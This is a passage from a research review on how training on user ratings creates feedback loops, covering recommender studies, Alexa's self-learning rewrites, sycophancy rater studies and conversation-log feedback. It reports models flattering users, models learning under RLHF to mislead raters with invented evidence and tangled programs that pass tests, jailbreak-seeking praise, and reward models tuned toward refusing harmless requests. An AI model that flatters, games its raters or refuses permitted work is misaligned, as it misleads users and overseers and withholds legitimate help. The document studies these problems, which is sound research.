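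Pooling preferences can be harmless. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the pooled ranking matches average benefit if people's departures from the average are independent across answers and have the same, reasonably well-behaved distribution for every answer. Ordinary noise in people's judgements may come close to meeting these conditions. The Pell Grant example doesn't meet them, because the benefit varies far more for the answer that mentions the grant. Giving strong preferences more weight would help there, but Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

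They also found that hidden context affected reward models trained on real annotations. Some annotators had chosen the more helpful of two responses, and others had chosen the less harmful. The researchers tested the models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. The model trained only on the harmlessness data scored the harmful response higher for about 4% of these prompts, compared with 25% for the model trained on both kinds of data. Because the hidden context here was the annotators' instructions, the experiment shows that pooling can override a concern but doesn't measure how often it overrides a minority of users.

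Borda count also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences, which makes coordinated voting more attractive.

### Answers that nobody sees

The rarer an answer becomes, the less evidence the company gets about it, as with corrections in the self-selection example. After ten rounds in the inflation example, B makes up 1.7% of answers. If users rate one answer in a thousand, a million answers produce about 983 ratings of A and 17 of B. If most people then came to prefer B, the company would have to notice this from 17 ratings, some of them accidental, and it could learn nothing about an answer that the model had stopped giving.

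The next reward model depends on the current policy in the same way, since it is trained on that policy's responses. Ordinary training treats the reward model as fixed while improving the policy. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (2026) proves that ignoring the policy's influence on the next reward model causes alignment collapse.

The best-developed analysis of exposure comes from research on recommender systems, which choose items such as videos or news articles to show people. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) models a user whose interest in an item can change whenever the system shows it. The paper calls the system degenerate if the user's interests move arbitrarily far from where they started. For an item that the system keeps showing, this happens under mild conditions. It is enough that interest above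 some level always has a chance of rising further, and interest below that level always has a chance of falling further. Interest can stay bounded if it tends to return to a resting level, as it might when people tire of something.

In the simulations, a click raised the user's interest in an item and the lack of a click lowered it. The system showed five of its 100 items at each of 5,000 steps. Four of the five selection methods soon narrowed to the five items in which interest grew fastest. Random selection also pushed interests towards extremes, but much more slowly.

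Exploration, which means sometimes showing items other than the predicted favourites, had mixed effects. When Jiang and colleagues added a little noise to a system that had perfect information about the user's interests, degeneration sped up because the noise led the system to items that were even more self-reinforcing. More noise slowed it again. The best remedy combined continued exploration with a steady supply of new items. This stopped degeneration in three of the methods, but not in the two that had perfect information about the user.

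These results come from simulations that assume users become more interested in what they click, so they can't show how often real users' interests behave this way. Unlike a recommender, a chatbot composes answers instead of choosing them from a catalogue. Being able to produce new answers should help, but training can make unusual ones so unlikely that they hardly ever appear.

### When a loop stays stable

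Some feedback loops do settle down. Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, consider a model that retrains on a growing dataset that includes its own outputs. In each round, people contribute *m* new labelled examples and the model contributes *k*. Suppose a newly trained model's bias always differs from that of its training data by at most δ, and that δ doesn't grow as the dataset does. The model's bias then never differs from that of the original human data by more than

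((*m* + *k*) / *m*) × δ

Even after infinitely many rounds, the limit is 5δ if the model supplies 80% of the new examples and 2δ if it supplies half.

The error δ depends heavily on how the model chooses its outputs. If two-thirds of a set of indistinguishable photographs show nurses and one-third show doctors, a model that always picks the most likely label will call everyone a nurse, and the next dataset will contain too many nurses. But if the model instead labels a random two-thirds as nurses, it preserves the original balance.

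Taori and Hashimoto tested this with several kinds of model:

- **Classifying images.** An image classifier began with data in which half the pictures showed dogs. With 80% of new labels coming from the model, its share of dog predictions rose by only 0.8 percentage points.
- **Labelling gender.** They looked at activities for which about 70% of the people in the original data were women. The first model already labelled 90% as women, and after 16 rounds the figure was 97%.
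- **Completing sentences.** A small language model, GPT-2, retrained for 13 rounds on data that included its own text. When it sampled its words, the average number of quotation marks, a rough sign of repetition, rose from 0.4 to 0.6. When it searched for the most probable text, the number rose from 2.5 to 5.7.

These experiments involved no user preferences, so they isolate the effect of reusing a model's output as training data. Preference optimisation is harder to stabilise in this way because it is designed to move the model away from the distribution of its data. Fresh human examples still limit the damage, as in the analysis by Ferbach and colleagues.

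*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies a broader class of loops, in which using a model changes the data it is later used on. For example, if a bank charges a borrower a higher interest rate because it predicts that they are likely to default, the higher rate makes default more likely. The paper calls a model stable if retraining it on the data that results from its use would produce the same model.

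They prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε × (smoothness / curvature) < 1

Here ε is the maximum shift in the data per unit of change in the model's parameters. Smoothness limits how abruptly the slope of the training loss can change, and curvature is a lower bound on how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. Retraining therefore settles if the model affects its data weakly enough and the loss has a well-defined minimum. If any of the conditions fails, retraining may never converge. In one of the paper's examples, the outcome is always 0 when the model predicts at least one half and 1 when it predicts less. Each retraining fits the model to the outcome that its last prediction produced, so its predictions alternate between 0 and 1 forever.

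Large language models don't meet the curvature condition, so the theorem can't guarantee that repeated retraining of a chatbot will converge. Keeping old data may help. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) proves that retraining converges for a broader class of problems when it uses data from earlier versions as well as the latest one.

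But a stable model can still be a bad one. The inflation example moves toward a stable state in which B has disappeared. Perdomo and colleagues show that the stable model is close to the best one when the model has little effect on its data and the loss curves steeply enough. However, *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives cases in which the only stable model is the worst possible choice, including some where retraining reliably converges to it.

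### Alexa's self-learning system

The closest evidence from a deployed assistant comes from Amazon's Alexa. *Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI Agents* (Ponnusamy, Roshan Ghias and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that learns from customers' rewordings how to repair failed requests. If Alexa hears "play maj and dragons" and finds nothing, some customers try again with "play imagine dragons". The system learns to make this substitution before Alexa interprets the request.

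The Alexa study used three months of anonymised logs from millions of customers and grouped requests into sessions, with at most 45 seconds between one request and the next. A session counted as a failure if the customer interrupted with a word such as "stop" or gave up after Alexa couldn't handle a request. Any other session counted as a success. The researchers then built a Markov chain, which gives the probabilities that one request leads to another and finally to success or failure. The system replaces a request when another one reachable from it is more likely to succeed, and it updates its list of replacements daily.

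In a live A/B test lasting more than two weeks, the rewrites cut the rate of failed requests by over 30% compared with no rewriting. Three months after launch, rewrites that significantly helped outnumbered those that significantly hurt by 11.8 to 1. The loop was useful, at least for mistakes that many customers made and corrected in the same way.

Popularity can override what a particular person asked for. Ponnusamy and colleagues found that the system sometimes replaced a specific request with a generic one such as "shuffle my songs". After a failure, customers tried many different things but often ended up making the same generic request. In one case, the system changed a request for the album Carter Five to Carter Four, probably because customers who couldn't get Carter Five had settled for Carter Four. To catch such errors, the team compared failure rates with and without each rewrite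 and blocked rewrites that failed more often than the original requests.

The rewrites caused a further problem by changing the feedback that the system later learned from. *Self-Aware Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI* (Ponnusamy, Mathialagan and colleagues, 2022) describes two ways this went wrong.

Suppose the system learns to rewrite the misheard request "play theme" as "play team by lorde". Customers now get the right song. If the logs credit that success to "play theme", the request appears to work without the rewrite, so the system drops it. The request then fails again, customers reword it, the system relearns the rewrite from their rewordings, and the cycle repeats. This resembles the alternating example from Perdomo and colleagues.

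Treating every rewrite as if the customer had said it causes the opposite error. If the system wrongly changes "play la da dee" to "play lady", it counts the resulting failures against the original request, which was fine. This makes the system more likely to keep rewriting the request, and it may recover slowly or never.

To fix this, the new system records rewrites separately and estimates the probability that customers do better with each one than without it. If a rewrite seems to help, the system treats it as a real step in the conversation. If not, the system largely ignores it and links the customer's original request directly to what they said next. The system also gives a rewrite less weight if what the customer says next sounds similar to it, since this suggests that the rewrite didn't capture what the customer meant.

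When the researchers repeatedly retrained both versions on new feedback, the old one got worse at choosing rewrites and the new one improved. In nearly six weeks of live A/B tests across six languages, the new version reduced failures by 23% to 31% compared with the old one. The new version also included a better method for handling requests that took several turns, so the live result doesn't isolate the effect of the fix. But in an offline test of which requests needed rewriting, most of the improvement came from the fix.

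Some popularity effects remained. Ponnusamy and colleagues report that when customers mean many different things by the same words, the system follows whichever meaning is most common in the latest data. If a widely used rewrite suddenly stops working, the system can keep using it until the volume of complaints is comparable to its long record of success. The team relied on separate, faster-updating checks to limit the harm.

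Alexa's logs show that a deployed assistant's own changes can corrupt its feedback and that careful record-keeping can help. But this system chose replacements from a table, mostly for short commands with a fairly clear right outcome. A chatbot that gives advice has no comparable sign that its answer was wrong.

### How much evidence there is for chatbots

There is little direct evidence that user feedback creates popularity loops in chatbots. The closest measurement is by Qiu, He and colleagues (2025). In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, they examined WildChat, a public collection of conversations with OpenAI's GPT models, and found sudden and lasting drops in the diversity of concepts in users' messages after new GPT versions came out. They interpret this as evidence of a loop in which models learn people's beliefs and then reinforce them.

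The interpretation is plausible, but a new version can also attract different users or encourage different uses. In some cases diversity rose over time. The study measured what people wrote, not what the models answered. It also can't separate the effect of training on ratings from the effects of other changes between versions.

Qiu and colleagues also show when such a loop becomes dangerous. In their model, a chatbot learns from *n* users, giving each user's belief a weight λ₁ relative to its own evidence, and each user gives the chatbot's belief a weight λ₂. Nobody realises that the chatbot is partly repeating what users told it, so everyone counts the same evidence more than once. Beliefs still converge to the truth if *n* × λ₁ × λ₂ is at most 1, but above 1 the group becomes confident in a false belief. With 100 users, this happens if both weights are just over 0.1. However, people may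 give less weight to any one person's view as the group grows, and fact-checking or other independent evidence also works against the loop.

Other studies measure the similarity between models' answers but don't trace it to user feedback. *The One-Word Census* (2026) compared 105 language models and found that when a model didn't give the most common answer, it tended to give the second most common. Models asked for something unusual mostly gave the most common unusual answer. According to the background review in *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026), studies most consistently attribute the loss of variety to post-training, the stage that includes preference optimisation. But post-training uses paid annotators' preferences, written examples and text from other models as well as user feedback. Experiments that repeat the whole feedback cycle often replace people with software. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation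 in Iterated RLHF* (2025), for instance, a larger reward model supplies the preferences.

None of these studies compares two otherwise identical chatbots over several updates, one trained on its users' ratings and the other not. Such an experiment would need a suitable measure of variety. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (2025) argues that general measures of difference in wording or meaning can miss the variety that matters for a task. That means different viewpoints for advice, and different methods of reaching the same correct answer for a maths problem.

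## Rater studies: do people score agreement higher?

The muscle example assumed that 60% of raters prefer a response that agrees with a user's false belief. Several studies have measured what people prefer, and the results depend heavily on who is rating and whether the user's claim deserved agreement.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) is the usual source for the claim that ratings reward sycophancy. The researchers first showed that five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta adjusted their answers to suit the user. For example, the assistants praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it, and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when the user doubted its answer. Human feedback had shaped all five, so the researchers looked for a cause there.

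"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" analyzed 15,000 pairs of responses from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of crowdworkers' choices. GPT-4 compared the responses in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs. A logistic regression then estimated how much each feature contributed to the crowdworkers' choices. It correctly predicted 71.3% of choices in pairs that were not used to fit it, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter preference model.

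Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which response crowdworkers preferred, though not always the best. But no feature changed the probability of a response being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, so a response that matched the user's beliefs would win at most about 56% of the time against an otherwise equal one that didn't. Crowdworkers also favoured truthful responses.

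The researchers then tested cases where agreement and truth conflict. They collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. For each, they generated 4,096 sycophantic answers and kept the one that a preference model scored highest. They compared this persuasive answer with either a bare correction or a correction that explained the mistake.

The preference model behind Claude 2 scored the sycophantic answer higher than the bare correction 95% of the time. Much of that 95% probably reflects a preference for fuller answers, because the model usually scored a correction with an explanation higher than the sycophantic answer. On the hardest misconceptions, however, it still scored the sycophantic answer higher than the explained correction 45% of the time.

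Crowdworkers compared the sycophantic answers only with corrections that included an explanation. They tended to prefer the corrections, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. The workers had no internet access and had not written the prompts, so the test measured whether outsiders could spot a persuasive falsehood, not whether people who hold a false belief like to hear it confirmed.

### Warranted and unwarranted agreement

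Raters can favor answers that agree with the user simply because the user is right. Suppose raters see 100 pairs of answers, each with one answer that agrees with the user and one that disagrees, and the user is right in 70 of them. Raters who care only about accuracy would choose the agreeing answer 70 times, which would look like a strong preference for agreement even though they have none.

Sharma and colleagues partly addressed this by including truthfulness as a feature. But they used GPT-4 to judge truthfulness, and when it wrongly judged a correct user to be mistaken, the regression could attribute the effect of truthfulness to agreement.

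Bhattacharjee and colleagues address the problem by judging the claim as well as the response. Their language-model grader labels each claim as valid, partially valid, invalid, unsupported, contested, based on religion or values, or unverifiable. It then gives the response an agreeability score from 0 for a strong challenge to 6 for explicit validation. The scores in between cover soft challenges, clarifying questions, neutral replies, omissions and implicit validation.

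The grader judges whether a claim needs correction and whether the response challenges it. It flags inappropriate agreement when the response fails to challenge a claim that needs correction, and inappropriate pushback when the response challenges a valid claim. A response can agree inappropriately without explicitly endorsing the claim. In one example, a user asks how vaccines cause autism, and the response calls the science "complex and still debated", which leaves the false premise unchallenged.

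The grader matched the majority of three human labellers on 92% of 299 responses and expert judgements on 93% of another 99. It agreed less with other language models on the preference data. Cohen's κ (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement) between pairs of graders ranged from 0.39 to 0.52 on whether a response agreed inappropriately, and from 0.29 to 0.41 on which of two responses was more agreeable. Random grading errors tend to shrink measured preferences towards zero, so the true preferences may be somewhat larger. Errors that the graders share could bias the results in either direction.

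### Three preference datasets

Bhattacharjee and colleagues applied the grader to Chatbot Arena, HH-RLHF and Community Alignment, and obtained 41,783 graded instances in which the user made at least one claim. The table shows how often people preferred the more agreeable response and how often they preferred the less agreeable one. The last column leaves out ties.

| Dataset | Preferred response more agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Gap (points) | More agreeable, ties excluded |
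|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | 52% |

The gap depends on how often two responses differ in agreeability and how often people then choose the more agreeable one. In HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, people chose the more agreeable response in 59% of the pairs that differed. This is close to the 60% in the muscle example, but it includes agreement with true claims as well as false ones.

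The datasets diverge when the results are split by the validity of the claim:

| Type of claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In these results, the preference for agreement is modest, varies between datasets and is often largest where agreement is appropriate. Bhattacharjee and colleagues argue that this weakens the simple explanation that ratings teach models to flatter because people generally like agreement. If that explanation were right, raters would prefer agreement broadly, and the evidence would be clearest where the user is wrong.

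This conclusion fits HH-RLHF and Community Alignment better than Chatbot Arena, where the gap on invalid moral and interpersonal claims is exactly what the simple story predicts. Small samples may make some of these gaps unreliable. The researchers reported any type of claim with more than 100 comparisons, and with only 100, chance could move a gap by up to 19 points in either direction. The true gap behind the −2.3 could therefore easily be zero, while the +23.4 is harder to attribute to chance, even though it is one of many results.

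Across all types of claim, people slightly preferred inappropriate agreement. The preferred response was more likely than its rival to agree inappropriately, by 2.3 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 2.0 in Chatbot Arena and 0.1 in Community Alignment. People also disliked unwarranted corrections. In Chatbot Arena, the preferred response was 4.1 points less likely to challenge a valid claim, about twice the difference for inappropriate agreement. This dislike could also teach a model to agree in general.

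The gap also varied with the user's attitude. In Chatbot Arena, it was 21.8 points on valid claims when users seemed closed to criticism and 13.4 when they invited it. On invalid claims, users who invited criticism slightly preferred the less agreeable response, with a gap of −3.5 points.

### Who wrote the prompts

These differences are a poor test of Shapira and colleagues' conjecture about author-coupled feedback, because the three datasets don't divide neatly into prompts the raters wrote and prompts other people wrote.

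Chatbot Arena's voters write their own prompts, whereas HH-RLHF's crowdworkers were paid to play the role of a user and usually had no personal problem to solve.

Community Alignment's annotators often rated responses to prompts they had written themselves. According to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, they earned $28 to $90 an hour and chose among four responses at each turn. Conversations lasted two to four turns, and annotators wrote every prompt after the first, so they wrote the prompts for at least half of the turns they rated. If writing the prompt were enough to create a strong preference for agreement, Community Alignment should show one, but its gap is small.

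Other differences could explain its small gap. For the opening turn, the researchers asked a model to write three responses reflecting diverse values and added a default response from Llama. People may choose differently when the options differ mainly in values. Language doesn't explain the small gap, which was only 0.7 points in the English part of the data. Annotators also explained 44% of their choices in writing, so researchers could check how often they cited support or agreement.

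### Rating advice about a personal conflict

People have a clearer stake in the answer in experiments on personal advice. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) reports three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States.

In the first two experiments, participants imagined being in a conflict adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum's users had judged the original poster to be in the wrong. Participants then read a reply that either approved or disapproved of the poster's actions. One experiment also varied how warm and human the reply sounded, and the other varied whether participants believed it came from a person or an AI. In the third experiment, participants talked with a chatbot for eight turns about a conflict from their own lives.

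The table shows the estimated effect of approval compared with disapproval, on seven-point scales.

| Experiment | Participants | Response quality | Would use again | Felt in the right | Willing to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, varied tone | 804 | +0.64 | +0.83 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined conflict, varied source | 801 | +0.90 | +0.96 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +0.46 | +0.61 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

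Participants rated approving responses higher and trusted them more, but these responses also made participants surer of themselves and less willing to apologise or change their behaviour. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who received disapproving responses apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who received approving ones.

In all three experiments, approval changed participants' view of their own conduct more than it changed their rating of the response. A company that saw only the ratings would learn that the approving version was somewhat more popular, but would miss the larger effect on how users judged themselves.

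Many participants described the approving model as objective, fair or honest. Its responses were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view, so participants had little to alert them to this omission. Participants rated advice lower if they believed it came from an AI, but the advice influenced their judgements just as much.

Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral condition because participants often took neutral responses as approval. The results therefore can't separate a liking for approval from a dislike of criticism. This matters most in the live chat. According to the 2025 preprint of the same title by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, one version of the chatbot was told to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. Some participants had presumably behaved well and so had good reason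 to rate the second version low.

Participants preferred approval even in the imagined conflicts, where it was unwarranted by the forum's verdict. The effect on quality ratings was smaller when people discussed their own conflicts, so the results don't support the idea that a personal stake strengthens the preference. However, this isn't a fair test, because people discussed their own conflicts in a long conversation but rated a single written reply to the imagined ones, and the two formats differ in too many ways.

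The live-chat result can be put on roughly the same scale as the preference datasets. Its confidence interval implies that the quality ratings differed by about a third of a standard deviation. If the ratings were roughly normally distributed, there would be about a 59% chance that a random participant who got approval gave a higher rating than a random one who got disapproval. Untied pairs in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena happen to give the same figure, although the comparisons are very different.

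### When raters approve of wrong answers

Persuasiveness can also raise ratings without making an answer better. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied persuasive but wrong answers in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They used small models that are now far out of date, but their experiment measured how people's approval and the true quality of answers changed during training, which researchers usually can't measure with preference datasets.

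In one task, a model answered a question about a long passage and argued for its answer. In the other, it wrote a program. The researchers trained the question-answering model with two different reward models, one fitted to Chatbot Arena votes and the other to people's judgements of similar arguments. They rewarded the programming model when its program passed the two simplest tests for each problem, because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

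Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program. They earned more for correct judgements.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
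| Questions, judgements of arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models became barely more accurate, if at all. They learned to invent convincing evidence, argue more consistently for wrong answers, and write tangled programs that passed the students' tests. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original model's, so carelessness doesn't explain their mistakes. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, accuracy improved and the wrong answers misled people far less often.

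The raters had no opinion for the model to repeat, so this wasn't sycophancy. But it shows that feedback gaming can raise approval even when raters are trying to be accurate and have money at stake. Ordinary users are usually under less pressure to check.

### From small gaps to trained behaviour

Wen and colleagues' result is also a reason not to dismiss small preferences in the data, because training can greatly amplify them. The measured size of a preference also depends partly on how the averages are calculated. The 2.0-point gap for inappropriate agreement in Chatbot Arena includes the 80% of pairs in which both responses had the fault or neither did, and those pairs can't show whether people prefer it. In the remaining pairs, people chose the faulty response 55% of the time, compared with 58% in HH-RLHF and just over 50% in Community Alignment.

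Suppose these percentages applied equally to every prompt with a claim that needs correction, and a model started by agreeing inappropriately 30% of the time. The earlier formulas would then give these rates after training:

| Source of preferences | β = 1 | β = 5 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 37% | 68% | 91% |
| Chatbot Arena | 35% | 56% | 78% |
| Community Alignment | 30% | 32% | 33% |

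A small average gap can therefore have a large effect on a trained model. But the calculation isn't a forecast, because preferences vary between prompts. Suppose people choose the inappropriately agreeing response 80% of the time on half the prompts and 30% of the time on the other half. The average is 55%, as in Chatbot Arena. At β = 10, the best policy would agree inappropriately almost always on the first half and almost never on the second, for an average of 50% instead of 78%. That lower average would make the problem look less serious, even though the model would fail almost every time on half the prompts.

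A small reward gap also changes behaviour most when a model already sides with users about half the time. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 widely used models on forum posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and found that the models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average.

Optimizing for a preference model's scores has had mixed effects on sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues used the Claude 2 preference model to choose the best of up to 32 responses from another model. The chosen responses were less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. But during Claude 2's own reinforcement learning, which used the same preference model, Claude 2 became more likely to repeat such mistakes and to give biased feedback on users' arguments. It was already sycophantic before this stage, so earlier training must have contributed.

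The researchers made a second version of the preference model by adding a request for truthful answers to the conversation it scored, and this version consistently selected less sycophantic responses. In a harder test, they drew 4,096 responses to each of the most difficult misconceptions from a deliberately sycophantic model. The response that the original preference model ranked highest was sycophantic about 75% of the time, whereas a perfect judge of truth would have chosen a sycophantic response about 25% of the time.

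Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested whether training amplifies a preference for agreement when an automated judge supplies the reward, but they didn't train a model on any of the three preference datasets. They chose 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophancy. A language model wrote scoring instructions for each value without being told about sycophancy. Its instructions for social harmony still favoured responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

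For each value, the researchers trained one copy of a small Llama model with instructions that emphasised the value and another with instructions that favoured the opposite. After 10 steps, inappropriate agreement was on average 0.3 percentage points more common when the instructions emphasised the value. After 1,000 steps, the difference was 3.0 points (39.9% versus 36.9%), and it was positive for all 20 values. The incentive therefore affected the model's behaviour, but slowly. The choice of values also favoured this result, since 20 values picked at random had effects in both directions.

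A chatbot can also become more agreeable without further training. In another experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a short profile of the user just before a message designed to invite sycophancy. Inappropriate agreement rose in every model, by 7.0 points on average, with increases ranging from 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else had little effect. The profiles were synthetic and probably clearer than most real ones, so the effect may be smaller in ordinary use. Still, if a company adds memory to its chatbot while training on ratings, a rise in agreement could come from either change.

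### Requested ratings and ordinary thumbs

None of these studies measures the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that people give in ordinary use. Crowdworkers and participants in experiments rate responses because someone asks them to. Chatbot Arena's voters come closest to ordinary users, but they visit a site designed for comparing models and see two responses at once.

Seeing two responses could make people less likely to reward sycophancy. Someone who believes that muscle turns into fat may reconsider if one answer agrees and the other explains why that is impossible. In an ordinary chat, the same person sees only the agreeing answer. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) describes how ChatGPT users on Reddit discovered sycophancy. Some asked another chatbot the same question, and others proposed a bad idea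 on purpose to see whether ChatGPT would object. These users resented the flattery once they noticed it.

Others wanted affirmation, especially people dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation. Noshin and colleagues found the posts by searching for words related to sycophancy, so they can't show how common either attitude is. But a thumbs-up could come from someone who knowingly welcomed support or from someone who mistook flattery for an honest opinion, and we can't tell which from the rating alone.

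In ordinary use, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings also depend on who chooses to give them, as in the self-selection example. Cheng and colleagues asked every participant for a rating, which removes this source of bias from their results but leaves its size in real use unknown. Measuring it would require a record of ordinary conversations, including unrated ones, and a separate judgement of whether each claim deserved agreement.

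## Conversation logs: what user feedback contains

Researchers study ordinary conversations mainly through two public collections. LMSYS-Chat-1M holds a million conversations, many of them from people who were comparing models. WildChat's users got free access to OpenAI's GPT models in exchange for their logs, so the conversations are closer to everyday use. Researchers infer what users thought of an answer from what the users wrote next.

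### Complaints and praise

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, developed the categories that Liu and colleagues later used. One of the three read the first 300 multi-turn conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M and excluded any that were offensive or not in English. Of the remaining 223 conversations, 77 contained feedback, with 101 instances in total.

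| Category | Example | Instances |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats or rephrases the request | "Actually, I wanted..." | 37 |
| Asks for something the answer should have included | "Was it like that?" | 24 |
| Points out an error and explains how to fix it | "No, I wanted..." | 18 |
| Points out an error without explaining | "That's incorrect" | 13 |
| Praises the answer | "Thank you!" | 9 |

Complaints outnumbered praise by about ten to one, probably because users can get a better answer by correcting the agent but not by thanking it.

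Three teams studied WildChat and reached very different estimates of how often users give feedback. Liu and colleagues labelled 34 conversations by hand and found feedback in 30 of the 34 messages that followed the model's first answer. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o sort the messages, and it labelled about 36% of follow-ups as new attempts at a request that included some feedback. In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) used another language model, which found feedback in only 18%. The teams defined feedback differently. The hand-labelled conversations were also longer than average, and users give more feedback in long conversations. Praise was rare in every count, at less than 2% of follow-ups for Jin and colleagues and 1% for Peng and colleagues.

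The definition of feedback can determine whether a message counts for or against an answer. Suppose a chatbot explains how to repot a plant, and the user then asks how much to water it. Don-Yehiya and colleagues would treat this as a mild complaint if the answer should have covered watering. Peng and colleagues treat relevant follow-up questions as "positive engagement", so their method could reward the same answer.

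Machine labelling adds further errors. Don-Yehiya and colleagues ran a language model on their hand-labelled conversations, and only 58 of the 134 passages it flagged matched a human label. They then used the model to extract 173,859 examples from the full collection. At the same error rate, more than half of these would be wrong, although the researchers thought many of the mismatches were debatable. In Liu and colleagues' test, GPT-4o-mini missed most of the feedback, and about four in ten of the turns it flagged contained none, according to the human labels.

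### Praise for answers that should have been refusals

From each collection, Liu and colleagues also took 1,000 prompts followed by praise, 1,000 followed by complaints and 1,000 chosen at random, and scored them all with an automatic toxicity detector. In both, the prompts followed by praise were slightly more toxic than the others.

One likely reason is that users praised models for not refusing inappropriate requests. Many of the praised LMSYS conversations were jailbreaks, attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules, and users praised the model to encourage it to go further. Such praise is a poor measure of the quality of the model's previous answer, and training on it would reward the model for complying with such requests.

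The difference in toxicity was small and based on unreliable machine labels. Praise also meant different things in the two collections. When quality was measured by how specific and demanding prompts were, those followed by praise had the lowest average quality in LMSYS but the highest in WildChat, possibly because WildChat users were praising good answers to difficult requests.

Refusals don't explain most complaints, since they made up less than 3% of responses and were about as common before praise as before complaints. But even a few complaints about refusals can strongly affect training, as Peng and colleagues found when they built a reward model from WildChat.

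The researchers sorted users' follow-ups into five levels, from explicit rejection to explicit satisfaction, and discarded the neutral ones, which left about 186,000 examples. A language model then checked for complaints about justified refusals and corrected only 572 labels, about 0.3% of the data.

| Test of the reward model | With the refusal check | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers a refusal when the request is sensitive | 90.4% | 28.5% |
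| Prefers a helpful answer when the request is harmless | 72.0% | 97.0% |

Without the check, the reward model learned that refusals are usually bad. Peng and colleagues present the check as a clear improvement, which it is for sensitive requests, but it also raised the error rate on harmless requests from 3% to 28%. A chatbot trained using the reward model with the check might be safer but refuse too often. Since a few hundred labels caused such large changes in both directions, user feedback seems a fragile basis for teaching a model when to refuse.

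### Training on praise and complaints

Don-Yehiya and colleagues (2024) trained three small models on about 8,400 answers that users had praised, and a human judge preferred the trained models to the originals in 69% to 81.5% of comparisons. Most of this improvement had little to do with praise, because the originals had never been trained to hold a conversation and almost any chat data would have helped. When the researchers trained the largest model on random answers from the same collection, GPT-4 preferred it to the original 75% of the time, compared with 78% for the model trained on praised answers.

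Liu and colleagues tested whether the content of complaints is useful. They took prompts whose answers had drawn complaints and had GPT-4o-mini write new answers, once from the prompt alone and once from the prompt, the original answer and the complaint. They then trained two 7-billion-parameter models, Vicuna and Mistral, to imitate the new answers. For comparison, they used KTO to train the same models on the original answers, with praise and complaints as labels.

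The table shows the results for WildChat. MT-Bench has 80 questions written to test chatbots, and WildBench uses longer and more complex requests from real users.

| Training data | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Original answers, labelled by praise and complaints | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
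| New answers to random prompts | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers to prompts that led to complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| The same, written with the complaint in view | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Using the complaints gave the best scores on MT-Bench but hurt scores on WildBench, where Vicuna did worse than before training. Using new answers to random prompts gave the best scores on WildBench, which means much of the benefit came from imitating a stronger model.

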